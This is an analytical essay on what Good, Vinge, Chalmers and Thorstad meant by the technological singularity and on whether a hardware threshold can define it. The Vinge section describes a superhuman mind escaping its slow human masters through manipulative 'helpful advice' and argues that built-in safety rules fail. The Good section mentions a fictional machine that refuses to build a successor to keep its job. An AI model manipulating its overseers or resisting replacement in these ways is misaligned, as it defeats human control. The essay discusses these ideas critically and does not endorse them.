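# The technological singularity: what Good and Vinge meant, and whether a hardware threshold can replace their definitions

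## What the word singularity has meant

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point in history, usually one that follows the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. In 2026 Elon Musk, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and several others said that it had arrived or begun. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collected their remarks. Marcus's *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* objected that, so far as he knew, none of the executives had defined the word. One answer is to define the singularity by measurement, as the point when machine hardware exceeds the brain in density and speed of processing.

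The word "singularity" has several definitions. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave one to the International Monetary Fund. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) described AI that speeds up science and technology until people struggle to keep pace. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) had earlier listed nine meanings already in use. Most involve accelerating change, but one, the inflexion point, is the moment when technological growth stops accelerating and begins to slow down. Two people who agree that "the singularity is here" may therefore expect opposite things of the next decade.

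### Two borrowed images

Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point where a function has no finite value. For example, 1/x equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, and it grows without limit as x shrinks toward 0. At x = 0 the formula gives no result because division by zero is undefined, though nothing dramatic happens in the world at that point.

Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where their equations give infinite density and infinite curvature of space and time. The event horizon is a boundary that surrounds the centre at some distance, and nothing inside it can get out, including light. If a probe sends out a radio pulse every second as it falls in, a ship waiting outside will receive only the pulses it sent before crossing the horizon.

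Eden, Moor and colleagues, in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection of essays, think that writers on technology took the word more from black holes than from mathematical functions. That seems right, but most of these writers use it to mean that nobody outside can see what comes next, which describes a black hole's horizon rather than the singularity at its centre. Sandberg complains that the mathematical meaning has led people to assume that a technological singularity must involve some quantity becoming infinite, and then to dismiss the subject as physically impossible.

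The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose remarks to Business Insider appear in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, pointed out that someone who falls into a black hole crosses the horizon without noticing. If the comparison with the singularity holds, people living through it may find it hard to tell whether or when it happened.

### Acceleration and a break

The earliest known use of "singularity" for human history comes from *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the mathematician by his friend Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes in how people live. He wrote that these gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

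Ulam's account is weak evidence of what von Neumann said. Ulam gives no date for the conversation and puts no quotation marks around the remark, so nobody can tell which words were von Neumann's and which were Ulam's. Ulam (1957) told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a December letter that he had written the first draft of the obituary "in haste". Later writers have made the remark more definite than it was. For example, Eden (2016) writes in *The Singularity Controversy* that von Neumann forecast the arrival of the singularity.

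The sentence also leaves out machine intelligence. Ulam describes von Neumann's work on computers and the theory of automata elsewhere in the same obituary, but the singularity sentence directly follows von Neumann's worry that humanity's interests might change and its present curiosity about science might cease. The sentence describes an accelerating process with a break at the end, but it gives no mechanism connecting the two and no quantity that anyone could plot.

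Eden and colleagues found the same pair, acceleration and discontinuity, in every account they collected, and they treated the two together as the mark of a singularity hypothesis. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes the template more explicit by splitting it into three parts:

- a quantity that grows;
- a claim that its growth accelerates;
- a claim that this growth leads to a break in human history.

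The template is useful mainly because it requires a writer to fill in the first line. The essays that Eden and colleagues discuss fill it variously with computations per second for a fixed sum of money, economic output, or the density of energy flowing through a system. Thorstad fills it with the general intelligence of artificial agents. These quantities need not rise together, and a break in one may leave the others unaffected. Eden later changed the formula. His 2016 version requires superintelligence, meaning intelligence orders of magnitude beyond the human, as well as acceleration and discontinuity. He explains that the 2012 version left it out only because it seemed implied. The change matters because runaway economic growth with no superintelligent mind behind it could satisfy the earlier formula but would fail the later one.

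The word "accelerating" is also ambiguous. A quantity that grows exponentially doubles at regular intervals, so it adds more units each year even though its percentage growth rate stays constant. Thorstad points out that intelligence growing at 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and that even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. He concludes that exponential growth is often too slow for the sudden upheaval the hypothesis describes, and that most of its defenders have had something faster in mind.

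In faster-than-exponential growth, the doubling time shrinks. Some curves of this kind still have a finite value on every future date. In others, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit before a fixed date, and the formula reaches infinity on that date. This is a finite-time singularity, the only kind of technological singularity that matches the mathematical use of the word. Exponential growth never produces one.

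### Three senses and three schools

Definitions also differ in strictness. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) distinguishes loose, moderate and strict senses of the word. In the loose sense, the singularity is ever more rapid technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the moderate sense, it is the intelligence explosion that the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965, in which machines design better machines. Chalmers considers this the core of the idea and uses the word this way himself. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence both go to infinity.

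Chalmers reaches the strict sense by adding a "speed explosion" to Good's intelligence explosion. Machines with human-level intelligence design faster processors, run on them, and so finish the next design sooner. Suppose that each design takes two years of the machine's own working time and doubles its speed. The first design takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on, so the infinite series adds up to four years. If each generation is also 10 percent more intelligent than the one before, intelligence passes every finite level within those four years. Chalmers grants that this is physically impossible. He argues that the two explosions are logically independent, because machines could become faster without becoming more intelligent, or the other way round. He stipulates that extra speed alone does not count as extra intelligence.

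Yudkowsky (2007), an early writer on the risks of AI, instead divided the field by argument into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

The core claim of Accelerating Change, which Yudkowsky associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth, usually exponential curves, which people can use to forecast with fair precision when AI will arrive. Event Horizon is the school of the writer Vernor Vinge. Its core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind from anything before it. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because knowing what such a mind will do would require being as intelligent as it is. The core claim of the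 Intelligence Explosion school, to which Good and Yudkowsky himself belong, is that minds able to improve minds create a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, until the process reaches physical limits.

Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, someone might forecast the year 2099 by extending today's trend in computer chips past the arrival of AI more intelligent than people. Making such a forecast contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim, and assuming that the old pace will hold once machines do the research contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim. So nobody can consistently believe all the strong claims, although popular writing often treats them as a single idea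 called "the singularity".

The two schemes line up only roughly.

| Yudkowsky's school | Nearest sense in Chalmers | What grows | Where the break comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change (Kurzweil) | Loose: the part about ever faster change | Technology in general | Where the curve passes a key threshold, such as human-level AI |
| Event Horizon (Vinge) | Loose: the part about unpredictable consequences | Intelligence, past the human level | Where human forecasts fail |
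| Intelligence Explosion (Good) | Moderate | The intelligence of minds that improve minds | Where they leave human intellect far behind |
| No school | Strict | Speed and intelligence together | The date on which both reach infinity |

The loose sense is suspect because it covers two schools that disagree about whether anyone can forecast the future. No school matches the last row. Sandberg lists infinite progress among his nine meanings but adds that few people, if any, find it plausible. His three main groupings (accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence) are close to Yudkowsky's schools.

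### Hardware as a stand-in

None of the rows defines the singularity by a hardware threshold, meaning some measured amount of computing hardware that would date it. One example of such a threshold is the density-speed inequality, which compares two substrates. A substrate is the physical material that does the processing, such as neurons in a brain or silicon chips in a computer. The inequality holds when a machine has more processing elements than the brain per unit of volume or mass, and those elements also operate faster than the brain's.

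Other hardware thresholds use FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations a machine does each second. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as 2.5 × 1.2. Brain cells do not multiply decimals, so any FLOP/s figure for a brain is an estimate of what a computer would need to do the same work.

These numbers matter mainly as a proxy for intelligence or the power to transform the world, which are harder to measure. A proxy is good only as long as it moves together with its target. Eden and colleagues give IQ as an example of a proxy that might fail. IQ tests rank people tolerably well, but a score may mean nothing for a superintelligent mind. Hardware has a similar weakness, and Chalmers's stipulation shows part of it. If extra speed alone adds no intelligence, the speed half of the density-speed inequality measures something other than intelligence.

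The inequality supplies only the first part of the three-part template. It does not require acceleration. In a simple model that Sandberg calls "linear takeover", human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence grows linearly and eventually exceeds it. Hardware could pass the brain's level at a similarly steady rate. The inequality also makes no claim about a break in history, so anyone who proposes it has to argue for the break separately.

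### What a replacement definition must do

Replacing a vague term with a measurable one is common and often works. Parents recognise a fever by a hot forehead, while doctors use a thermometer reading. The reading is a good replacement because it picks out largely the same patients, lets a doctor draw the same conclusions (such as the need to look for an infection), and gives any two people with a thermometer the same answer. A new definition of the singularity has to meet the same three requirements.

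A replacement definition must pick out the same event as the original. Good and Vinge described slightly different events, so anyone who proposes a replacement has to say whose definition it replaces, and then look for cases that fit one definition but not the other. For example, contributors to LessWrong, an online forum where much of this discussion has taken place, note that an intelligence explosion could begin with people who have altered genes or computer implants in their brains. Good's feedback loop would then be running even if no machine had passed the brain in density or speed.

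A replacement definition must also support the same inferences. People want to know whether the singularity has happened because they think it means that machines will soon far exceed human abilities, or that long-range plans are no longer reliable. Yudkowsky made this objection to the inflexion-point definition from an older list of frequently asked questions. He asked what made that moment interesting apart from its definition, and what its consequences were. He held that a thesis needs "an internal structure of argument, not just a definition". His objection applies to any hardware threshold. A level of chip performance can be defined exactly, but a reader may still ask what happens once chips reach it.

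Finally, people must be able to check it. Eden and colleagues wanted the singularity hypothesis restated as a "coherent and falsifiable conjecture", and they asked their contributors what evidence could refute or support it and which metrics show that progress is accelerating. A measured threshold looks strongest on this requirement, though a definition can be checkable without a number. In *AI singularity explained*, Shivam regards recursive self-improvement, the loop in which an AI system improves the process that produces its successors, as a threshold that observers can in principle check, because a system is either doing it or not. The distinction is probably less clear than that. Shivam also quotes Altman's 2025 description of a "larval version" of the loop, with people still involved, and an observer would have to decide how much human help is too much. A numerical threshold avoids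 this kind of dispute only if people can agree on what to count in the machine and in the brain.

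## Good's definition: a machine that can design better machines

I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that such a machine would set off an "intelligence explosion", but he did not call this event a singularity.

The whole argument fits into one paragraph of the paper. Split into steps, it runs:

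1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.
5. The explosion would leave human intelligence far behind.
6. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

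Step 1 is a definition, and step 2 is hard to deny. Step 3 is less secure, because "better" could mean better than people can design or better than the machine itself. The first two steps support only the first reading, but the explosion needs the second. Chalmers fills this gap by arguing that if people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is a better designer than people are, then it can design a machine better than any that people can design, and therefore better than itself.

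Good compares the machine with any one man, but a large team would probably build it over many years, and a machine that outperforms each engineer separately might not outperform all of them working together. It is more likely to do so if it far surpasses each engineer, as the definition requires, or if many copies of it run at once, but Good does not say how large the margin must be.

Most of the argument depends on step 4, which Good asserts without proof. For an explosion to occur, each machine has to design a successor that is also a better designer, and the gains must not shrink too fast. Chalmers gives the example of a 10 percent gain in intelligence that leads to a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. If the gains kept halving like this, the machines would never be more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the designer of the first.

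Good had been just as confident in earlier work. In a lecture at IBM in December 1958, printed as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he said that once a machine was "good enough", people could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" would "clearly" occur. "Good enough" is a much lower standard than surpassing people at everything. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) also wrote "unquestionably", but about an explosive development in science. A note explains that "explosive" means far faster than has ever occurred in any science.

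But in the 1962 essay Good also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling below the level of gifted people, a doubt the famous paragraph leaves out. If so, he thought the main hope of an explosion would lie in specially bred men and women, who might then find a way to remove the ceiling. He considered it "odds on" that no ceiling existed, but gave no argument for those odds.

Good also infers what would happen from what the machine could design. He mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He answers that the machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. This answer covers a machine that fears replacement, but not one that has no interest in improvement or whose owners forbid it.

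The condition about docility applies only to step 6. The explosion goes ahead whether or not the machine is docile, but docility determines whether people can safely stop inventing. Chalmers's quotation of the paragraph ends just before this condition, while Vernor Vinge's in *Technological Singularity* includes it. Omitting the condition makes the sentence read as an unconditional promise, although the promise depends on a problem of control that Good does not solve. In the 1958 lecture, he had said that the outcome could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that it was important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

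### The machine Good had in mind

Most of the paper's more than fifty pages are about how brains store and recall meaning and how a machine might do the same. It opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good thought the first one would probably be a vast artificial neural network working closely with an ordinary computer, which would handle the more formal calculations.

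He based this on a comparison of brain and computer hardware. By his figures, the human cerebral cortex has about five billion neurons, each with 20 to 80 dendrites (branches that receive signals) and thousands of synapses (junctions with other neurons). He expected large computers to reach a billion pulses per second by 1980, and eventually to be probably about a million times faster than the brain. But the brain does far more things at once than any computer of the 1960s could. He therefore thought it fairly probable that the machine would have to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units working at the same time. Tiny radio transmitters and receivers might connect the units. Two artificial neurons on nearly the same frequency would count as connected, and the machine would learn by bringing their frequencies closer together.

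Good was also uncertain about this. Neurons are unreliable, so the brain needs a lot of redundancy, and a machine with reliable parts might need far fewer operations per second.

He was therefore already comparing brains and machines by number of elements and by speed, much as the density-speed inequality does, but he left both out of his definition. Other remarks in the paper suggest why neither would have fitted it well. Good notes that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a person, and adds that perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent. He also argues that builders can substitute money and complexity for ingenuity. A well-designed machine of 10⁹ components might be educable to ultraintelligence, and a much more carelessly designed one of 10¹³ components might be equally good. These numbers are guesses, but the lower is a fifth of Good's neuron count for the cortex and the higher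 is 2,000 times that count. On his view, then, an ultraintelligent machine could arrive well before hardware matched the brain or long afterwards.

The middle of the paper modifies an idea from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that a thought corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that fire together. In Good's version, an assembly dominates the cortex for up to about half a second and often stands for a word or a familiar phrase. When it tires and breaks up, smaller and more tightly connected groups of its neurons, which Good calls subassemblies, stay active, typically for about ten seconds. They help to determine which assembly fires next, so they carry the context of a sentence from one word to the next. Long-term memory is stored in the strengths of the synapses. When a person recalls a statement, the active subassemblies are the physical form of its meaning.

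Good thought that meaning exists to save space. If people can express every idea in a hundred sentences, a brain that stored sentences would need 10,000 links to associate two ideas, one from each sentence for the first idea to each sentence for the second. A brain that stored meanings would need only one link. A machine on a limited budget would have to save space in the same way, so Good expected it to handle language well. He thought it could learn meaning as a child does, through reward and punishment.

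The argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on any of this. The subassembly theory proposes a way to build the first machine, and Good says he cannot guess what principles later machines will use, since ultraintelligent machines will design them. If the theory is wrong, the first machine may take longer to build or look different, but steps 1 to 6 don't change. Turning Good's definition into a hardware comparison would therefore mean relying on his guess about how the first machine will be built.

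### Cost, value and date

Good estimated that simulating all the neurons of a brain would cost about $100 billion, at $10 per artificial neuron. To value the result, he used C. F. Carter's estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world. Good valued an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", or a million times as much, but said this value could be positive or negative, because the machine might give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely or might make people redundant. He doubted that anyone would put up more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million.

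Good's discussion of cost contains another unproved step. B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that twice the money would buy ultraintelligence. He offers no calculation for this. He seems to have reasoned that the early stages are the hard ones, since he expected most of the struggle to be in building a machine as intelligent as an ape. In 1962 he had put the main difficulty even lower, at a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a baby's intelligence would then cost many times more, but that going from an ordinary baby to the baby Newton would add only a small percentage.

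If Good was right about this, human-level machines and ultraintelligent ones would arrive close together. In the 1958 lecture, he suggested that mechanical brains would not be very useful until they came near a "critical size", and that there would then be only a short transition from having no very good machine to a great many exceedingly good ones.

Good's dates were too early. In 1958 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, or about 13 to 30 years. In 1962 he guessed 1978. In 1965 he concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not be built within the twentieth century, and that it would transform society in an unimaginable way. Nobody had built one by 2000. The missed dates count against his forecasting and his estimates of difficulty, but they don't refute his argument, because none of its premises contains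 a date.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers replaced Good's single leap with three smaller ones. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is then:

- Equivalence premise: there will be AI before long.
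- Extension premise: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- Amplification premise: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
- Conclusion: there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each line also includes the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops an intelligent system from using its ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Lacking the ability does not count as a defeater, because otherwise the argument would amount to little more than the claim that an explosion will happen unless something prevents it.

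To support the equivalence premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. He also points out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

The extension premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children is not extendible, and copying a brain ever more accurately is not obviously extendible either, because beyond some point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible, since its users can improve the algorithm or train for longer. The premise has the same role as Good's guess about doubling the cost, but Chalmers gives a reason for it.

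The amplification premise is Good's step 4. Chalmers numbers the machines in order, starting with AI₁, the first AI+, and each machine creates the next. If every machine can create a successor that improves on it by at least some fixed ratio, the series reaches AI++ after a finite number of steps. The reason to expect such successors is the "proportionality thesis", which holds that whenever a designer's intelligence rises, its skill at designing intelligent systems rises in proportion.

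Suppose that people can build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than themselves, and that the thesis holds. The machine can then build one at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and 49 such generations produce more than a hundredfold increase. If the process stops after five generations, the total gain is only 61 percent. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one kind of machine that people can build, and only for enough generations to reach AI++.

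This reasoning treats intelligence as a number, and Chalmers concedes that the result depends on the scale. If the argument works on one measure of intelligence, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He therefore restates it without intelligence. Take any capacity G that observers can compare between systems, such as programming ability. For a system x, let G′(x) be the highest value of G in anything that x has the capacity to create. G is self-amplifying, starting from people, if two conditions hold:

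- G′ is greater than G for people, so they can create a system that outdoes them.
- Along the line of machines that follows, multiplying G by some factor multiplies G′ by at least that factor.

If both hold and no defeater intervenes, G explodes. The explosion matters only if a large enough rise in G also raises some other capacity H, such as the ability to do science. For example, programming ability might explode without making machines any wiser.

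The restatement also removes an unnecessary requirement from Good's definition. Good requires a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, but his argument depends only on its ability to design machines. A machine that could design better machines but couldn't write a decent poem would still start the intelligence explosion he described, even though it wouldn't meet his definition.

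### Objections to the growth assumption

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes the amplification premise. He first argues that sustained growth over many orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim, so its defenders need many excellent reasons for it, and showing that it is physically possible is not enough.

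Thorstad's most important objection is that good ideas become harder to find, which bears on the proportionality thesis. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years, continued from 1971 to 2014 only because research spending rose enormously while the productivity of that research fell eighteen-fold. Thorstad argues that the difficulty lies in the problem rather than the researcher, so machines would face it too.

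Defenders mostly accept this, and reply that a more capable line of machines also supplies more research effort. The question is which grows faster. Economists often write the growth rate of a technology as

growth rate = c × Rᵝ′ ÷ Aᵝ, with β′ usually written λ,

where A is the level of the technology, R is the research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI systems do the research, so that R rises in proportion to A, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2 to the power λ − β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, growth speeds up by about 15 percent per doubling. With the two values swapped, it slows by about 13 percent. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so Thorstad's observation does not settle the matter alone.

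The outcome depends on whether the ratio λ/β is above or below 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses evidence from software research, the nearest field with reasonable data. The returns there may be high enough for accelerating growth, but the evidence is inconclusive. Yudkowsky had recast Good's paragraph in similar terms, as a question about the returns on reinvesting intelligence in more intelligence. This seems the right way to read step 4, although Good wrote "unquestionably" about a result that depends on a number researchers have not yet determined.

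Thorstad's second objection is about bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process became infinitely fast and the remaining tenth did not speed up, the whole process would be only ten times faster. Better AI may need new chip factories, mines and power stations, which take time to build however intelligent the builder is. This objection applies mainly to Chalmers's "soon after", although a permanent bottleneck would stop the amplification altogether.

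*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) states the disagreement in economic terms. AI research uses thinking and computing power. If more thinking can substitute for more computing power, for instance through better-chosen experiments, the loop can continue on a fixed stock of chips. If each is of little use without more of the other, the loop stalls. Sceptics expect the second case because testing ideas eventually requires experiments that use a lot of computing power.

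*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes both objections in one model. Ideas get harder to find, and only people can do some of the research tasks. Research capacity then grows at the slower of two rates: the growth rate of effective computing power, and the rate at which the human bottleneck eases as the share of human-only tasks shrinks. An explosion follows only if the resulting returns, r*, exceed 1. At r* = 1.2, each extra percent of cumulative research raises the growth rate by 0.2 percent, and at 0.8 it lowers the growth rate by the same amount. An explosion can therefore happen while a bottleneck remains, provided the bottleneck eases quickly enough.

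Physical limits are a weaker objection to the argument. Thorstad notes that the best chips use transistors only about ten times the diameter of an atom, that packing them more densely risks overheating, and that new factories cost billions. Chalmers agrees that the laws of physics set limits, but sees little reason to think that human brains are close to them. Good and Chalmers need only enough growth for machines to far surpass people. Thorstad can still answer that growth may slow long before it reaches any absolute limit.

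He also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than hardware. The best circuits went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites work by Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, where exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. Chalmers's warning about scales applies here, because chess ratings are logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. The objection is still serious for anybody who infers intelligence from hardware, though Good's two component counts show that he did not.

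Finally, Thorstad argues that defenders have offered too little positive evidence. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says a fairly small advantage in design ability let Turing design a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the very start of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it cannot show what happens after many rounds of improvement. The comparison also treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing, though some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and much worse at designing computers. Thorstad similarly criticizes Bostrom, who assumed in 2014 that improvement gets easier as machines become more intelligent and cited Moore's law as support. The growing research effort behind Moore's law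 suggests that improvement gets harder.

These criticisms defeat the arguments they address, which leaves the amplification premise unproved but does not refute it. One example cannot establish a general thesis, and Chalmers himself named diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He also argued that even if the gain in intelligence were limited, combining it with a large gain in speed would produce at least some of the effects of an explosion. He thought the most likely obstacle was motivational, since people or machines might be able to build better successors and choose not to.

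### A relation between designer and product

Good did not present his definition as a measurement, but it contains a relation that can be measured, between a designer and what it designs. Chalmers writes this as the comparison of G′ with G. An experimenter could test a machine on a capacity that matters for design, such as programming ability, have it build a successor without human help, and give the successor the same test. A higher score for the successor would support step 3. Testing step 4 would require several generations, to show whether the gains hold up or shrink.

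Such a test is hard to run well while people still do some of the AI research. A successor might also do better on the test without being a better designer, and Thorstad raises the same objection to the Turing example.

Counting components would not make the test any easier, because a count describes one machine at a time. Two machines with identical chips have the same density and speed, but if one forecasts the weather and the other designs AI systems, only the second can have a successor to compare it with. Better hardware can let a designer try more designs in a day, but the experimenter would still have to test what the designer produces to find out how much the hardware helps.

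## Vinge's definition: a point past which people cannot predict

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer and mathematician at San Diego State University, thought that Good had described the runaway correctly but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Good had asked what an ultraintelligent machine could build, and Vinge thought people could foresee very little of the world that would result.

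In a 2001 interview, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He put the idea into print in January 1983, in a 900-word piece for the magazine *Omni*. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". As evidence, Vinge, a science fiction writer himself, said that writers in the genre could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. To set a story more than a century ahead, they had to put a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

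In Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the characters are in stasis during the singularity and come out to find Earth mysteriously empty of people. In a summary that Yudkowsky quoted in a 1998 post, the programmer Hal Finney noted that advanced AI does not seem to have been the cause. The clues suggest that technology was joining people into a group mind.

### The argument of 1993

The full argument came ten years after the *Omni* piece, at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, begins with four ways in which technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

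- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up", together with their users, as one superhuman entity;
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvements to the human mind.

Only the first is plainly Good's ultraintelligent machine. Vinge used the name Intelligence Amplification for the routes that combine people with computers and networks. He thought it was very likely easier than pure AI, because the human brain already contains solutions to the hardest problems. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

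Vinge then argued that progress will be much faster when greater-than-human intelligence drives it, partly because of Good's loop, in which the new minds create still more intelligent ones. He also drew a comparison with evolution. If the climate cools, wolves grow thicker coats over many generations, because the wolves with thin coats die. In Vinge's terms, the world acts as its own simulator, and natural selection can test a design only by letting animals live or die with it. A person can imagine the winter, see what would go wrong and make a coat before the snow falls. Vinge estimated that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He thought that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would create a world as different from the human past as people are from other animals.

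Vinge concludes that the arrival of these minds is a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". This is the least supported step in his argument, because the comparison with evolution explains why the new minds might be fast, but a fast process can still be predictable. When he asks what happens a month or two after the event, he admits he has only analogies to offer, and he gives the rise of humankind as one.

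### Four claims in one essay

The essay makes four claims that could be true or false independently: technology will create superhuman intelligence, progress will accelerate, people will be unable to predict what follows, and they will lose control of it. For example, a superhuman machine might work slowly and obey its owners. A prisoner may know the guards' routine and be unable to change it, while a company may still be able to dismiss its best inventor even if it can't predict his next idea.

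In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people, including Good, to comment on Vinge's idea, as he describes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, though Good was not among them. Vinge replied to each, and a two-week debate followed on the Extropians email list, whose members discussed radical future technology.

Nick Bostrom, one of the thirteen, asked which claims belonged to the definition. He described a case in which superintelligence arrives and progress becomes extremely fast, but people can still predict what comes next, and asked whether this would be no singularity or one that Vinge had misdescribed. In reply, Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that people could plausibly create superhuman intelligence if technical progress continues for a few more years, and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable"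 than those of the past.

Neither of the two points involves acceleration. Vinge called it only a plausible side effect, though he expected the transition to be extremely fast. In notes he added to *Technological Singularity* in 2003, he distinguished a "hard takeoff", which takes a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff", which takes decades or perhaps more than a century. Both count as the singularity, so his definition doesn't require a particular speed.

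This retreat was probably wise, because Hanson had attacked the link between fast minds and fast progress. In the email debate by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he pointed out that progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed. He added that processors had become vastly faster during the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of progress. Finney replied that computers might still be too small a share of the world's thinking power to make a difference. He suggested that if they had millions of times the computing power of humanity, and methods as good as ours, the ability to solve problems might rise by a similar factor. Hanson answered that if computing power kept growing at its present rate, this would give a doubling time of perhaps two years, which might still be too slow for Vinge's scenario.

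The two points also omit loss of control, which Vinge had discussed at length in 1993. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. One day for the masters would be more than 2,700 years for the prisoner, who would surely come up with "helpful advice" that led to an escape. Vinge also doubted that designers could make a superhuman mind safe by building rules into it. He argued that rules strict enough to work would make the machine less capable, and that competition would favour more dangerous machines built without such rules.

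The prisoner thinks faster than the masters but no better, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" means a better mind, and he thought it was the better guide to the world after the singularity. To show the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's experience. He evidently thought it would not. The speed half of the density-speed inequality therefore measures the kind of superhumanity that Vinge considered less important.

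Hanson was disappointed with the two points, complaining that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge's dramatic opinions about timing and speed were separate from the concept and undefended. The complaint is mostly fair, since the shorter claim is easier to defend because it omits much of what made the essay alarming.

### The forecast and the signs

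Vinge's thirty-year forecast applies to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. In his 2003 notes he still thought the range reasonable. When Wired asked him how far he would travel in time, in the 1995 interview *Singular Visionary*, he chose fifty years into the future. He said that by then the singularity would have happened, or people would probably know in detail why it couldn't.

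Vinge also listed signs of an approaching singularity. The difficulty that science fiction writers already felt would spread to other creative work. He had heard comic book writers worry about how to create spectacular effects when ordinary technology could produce anything visible. Machines would take over increasingly high-level work, leaving productive work to a small and shrinking elite, and true technological unemployment would finally arrive. Ideas would also spread faster. When Vinge began writing, a new idea could take decades to enter the culture. By 1993 he thought it took about eighteen months, though he acknowledged that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

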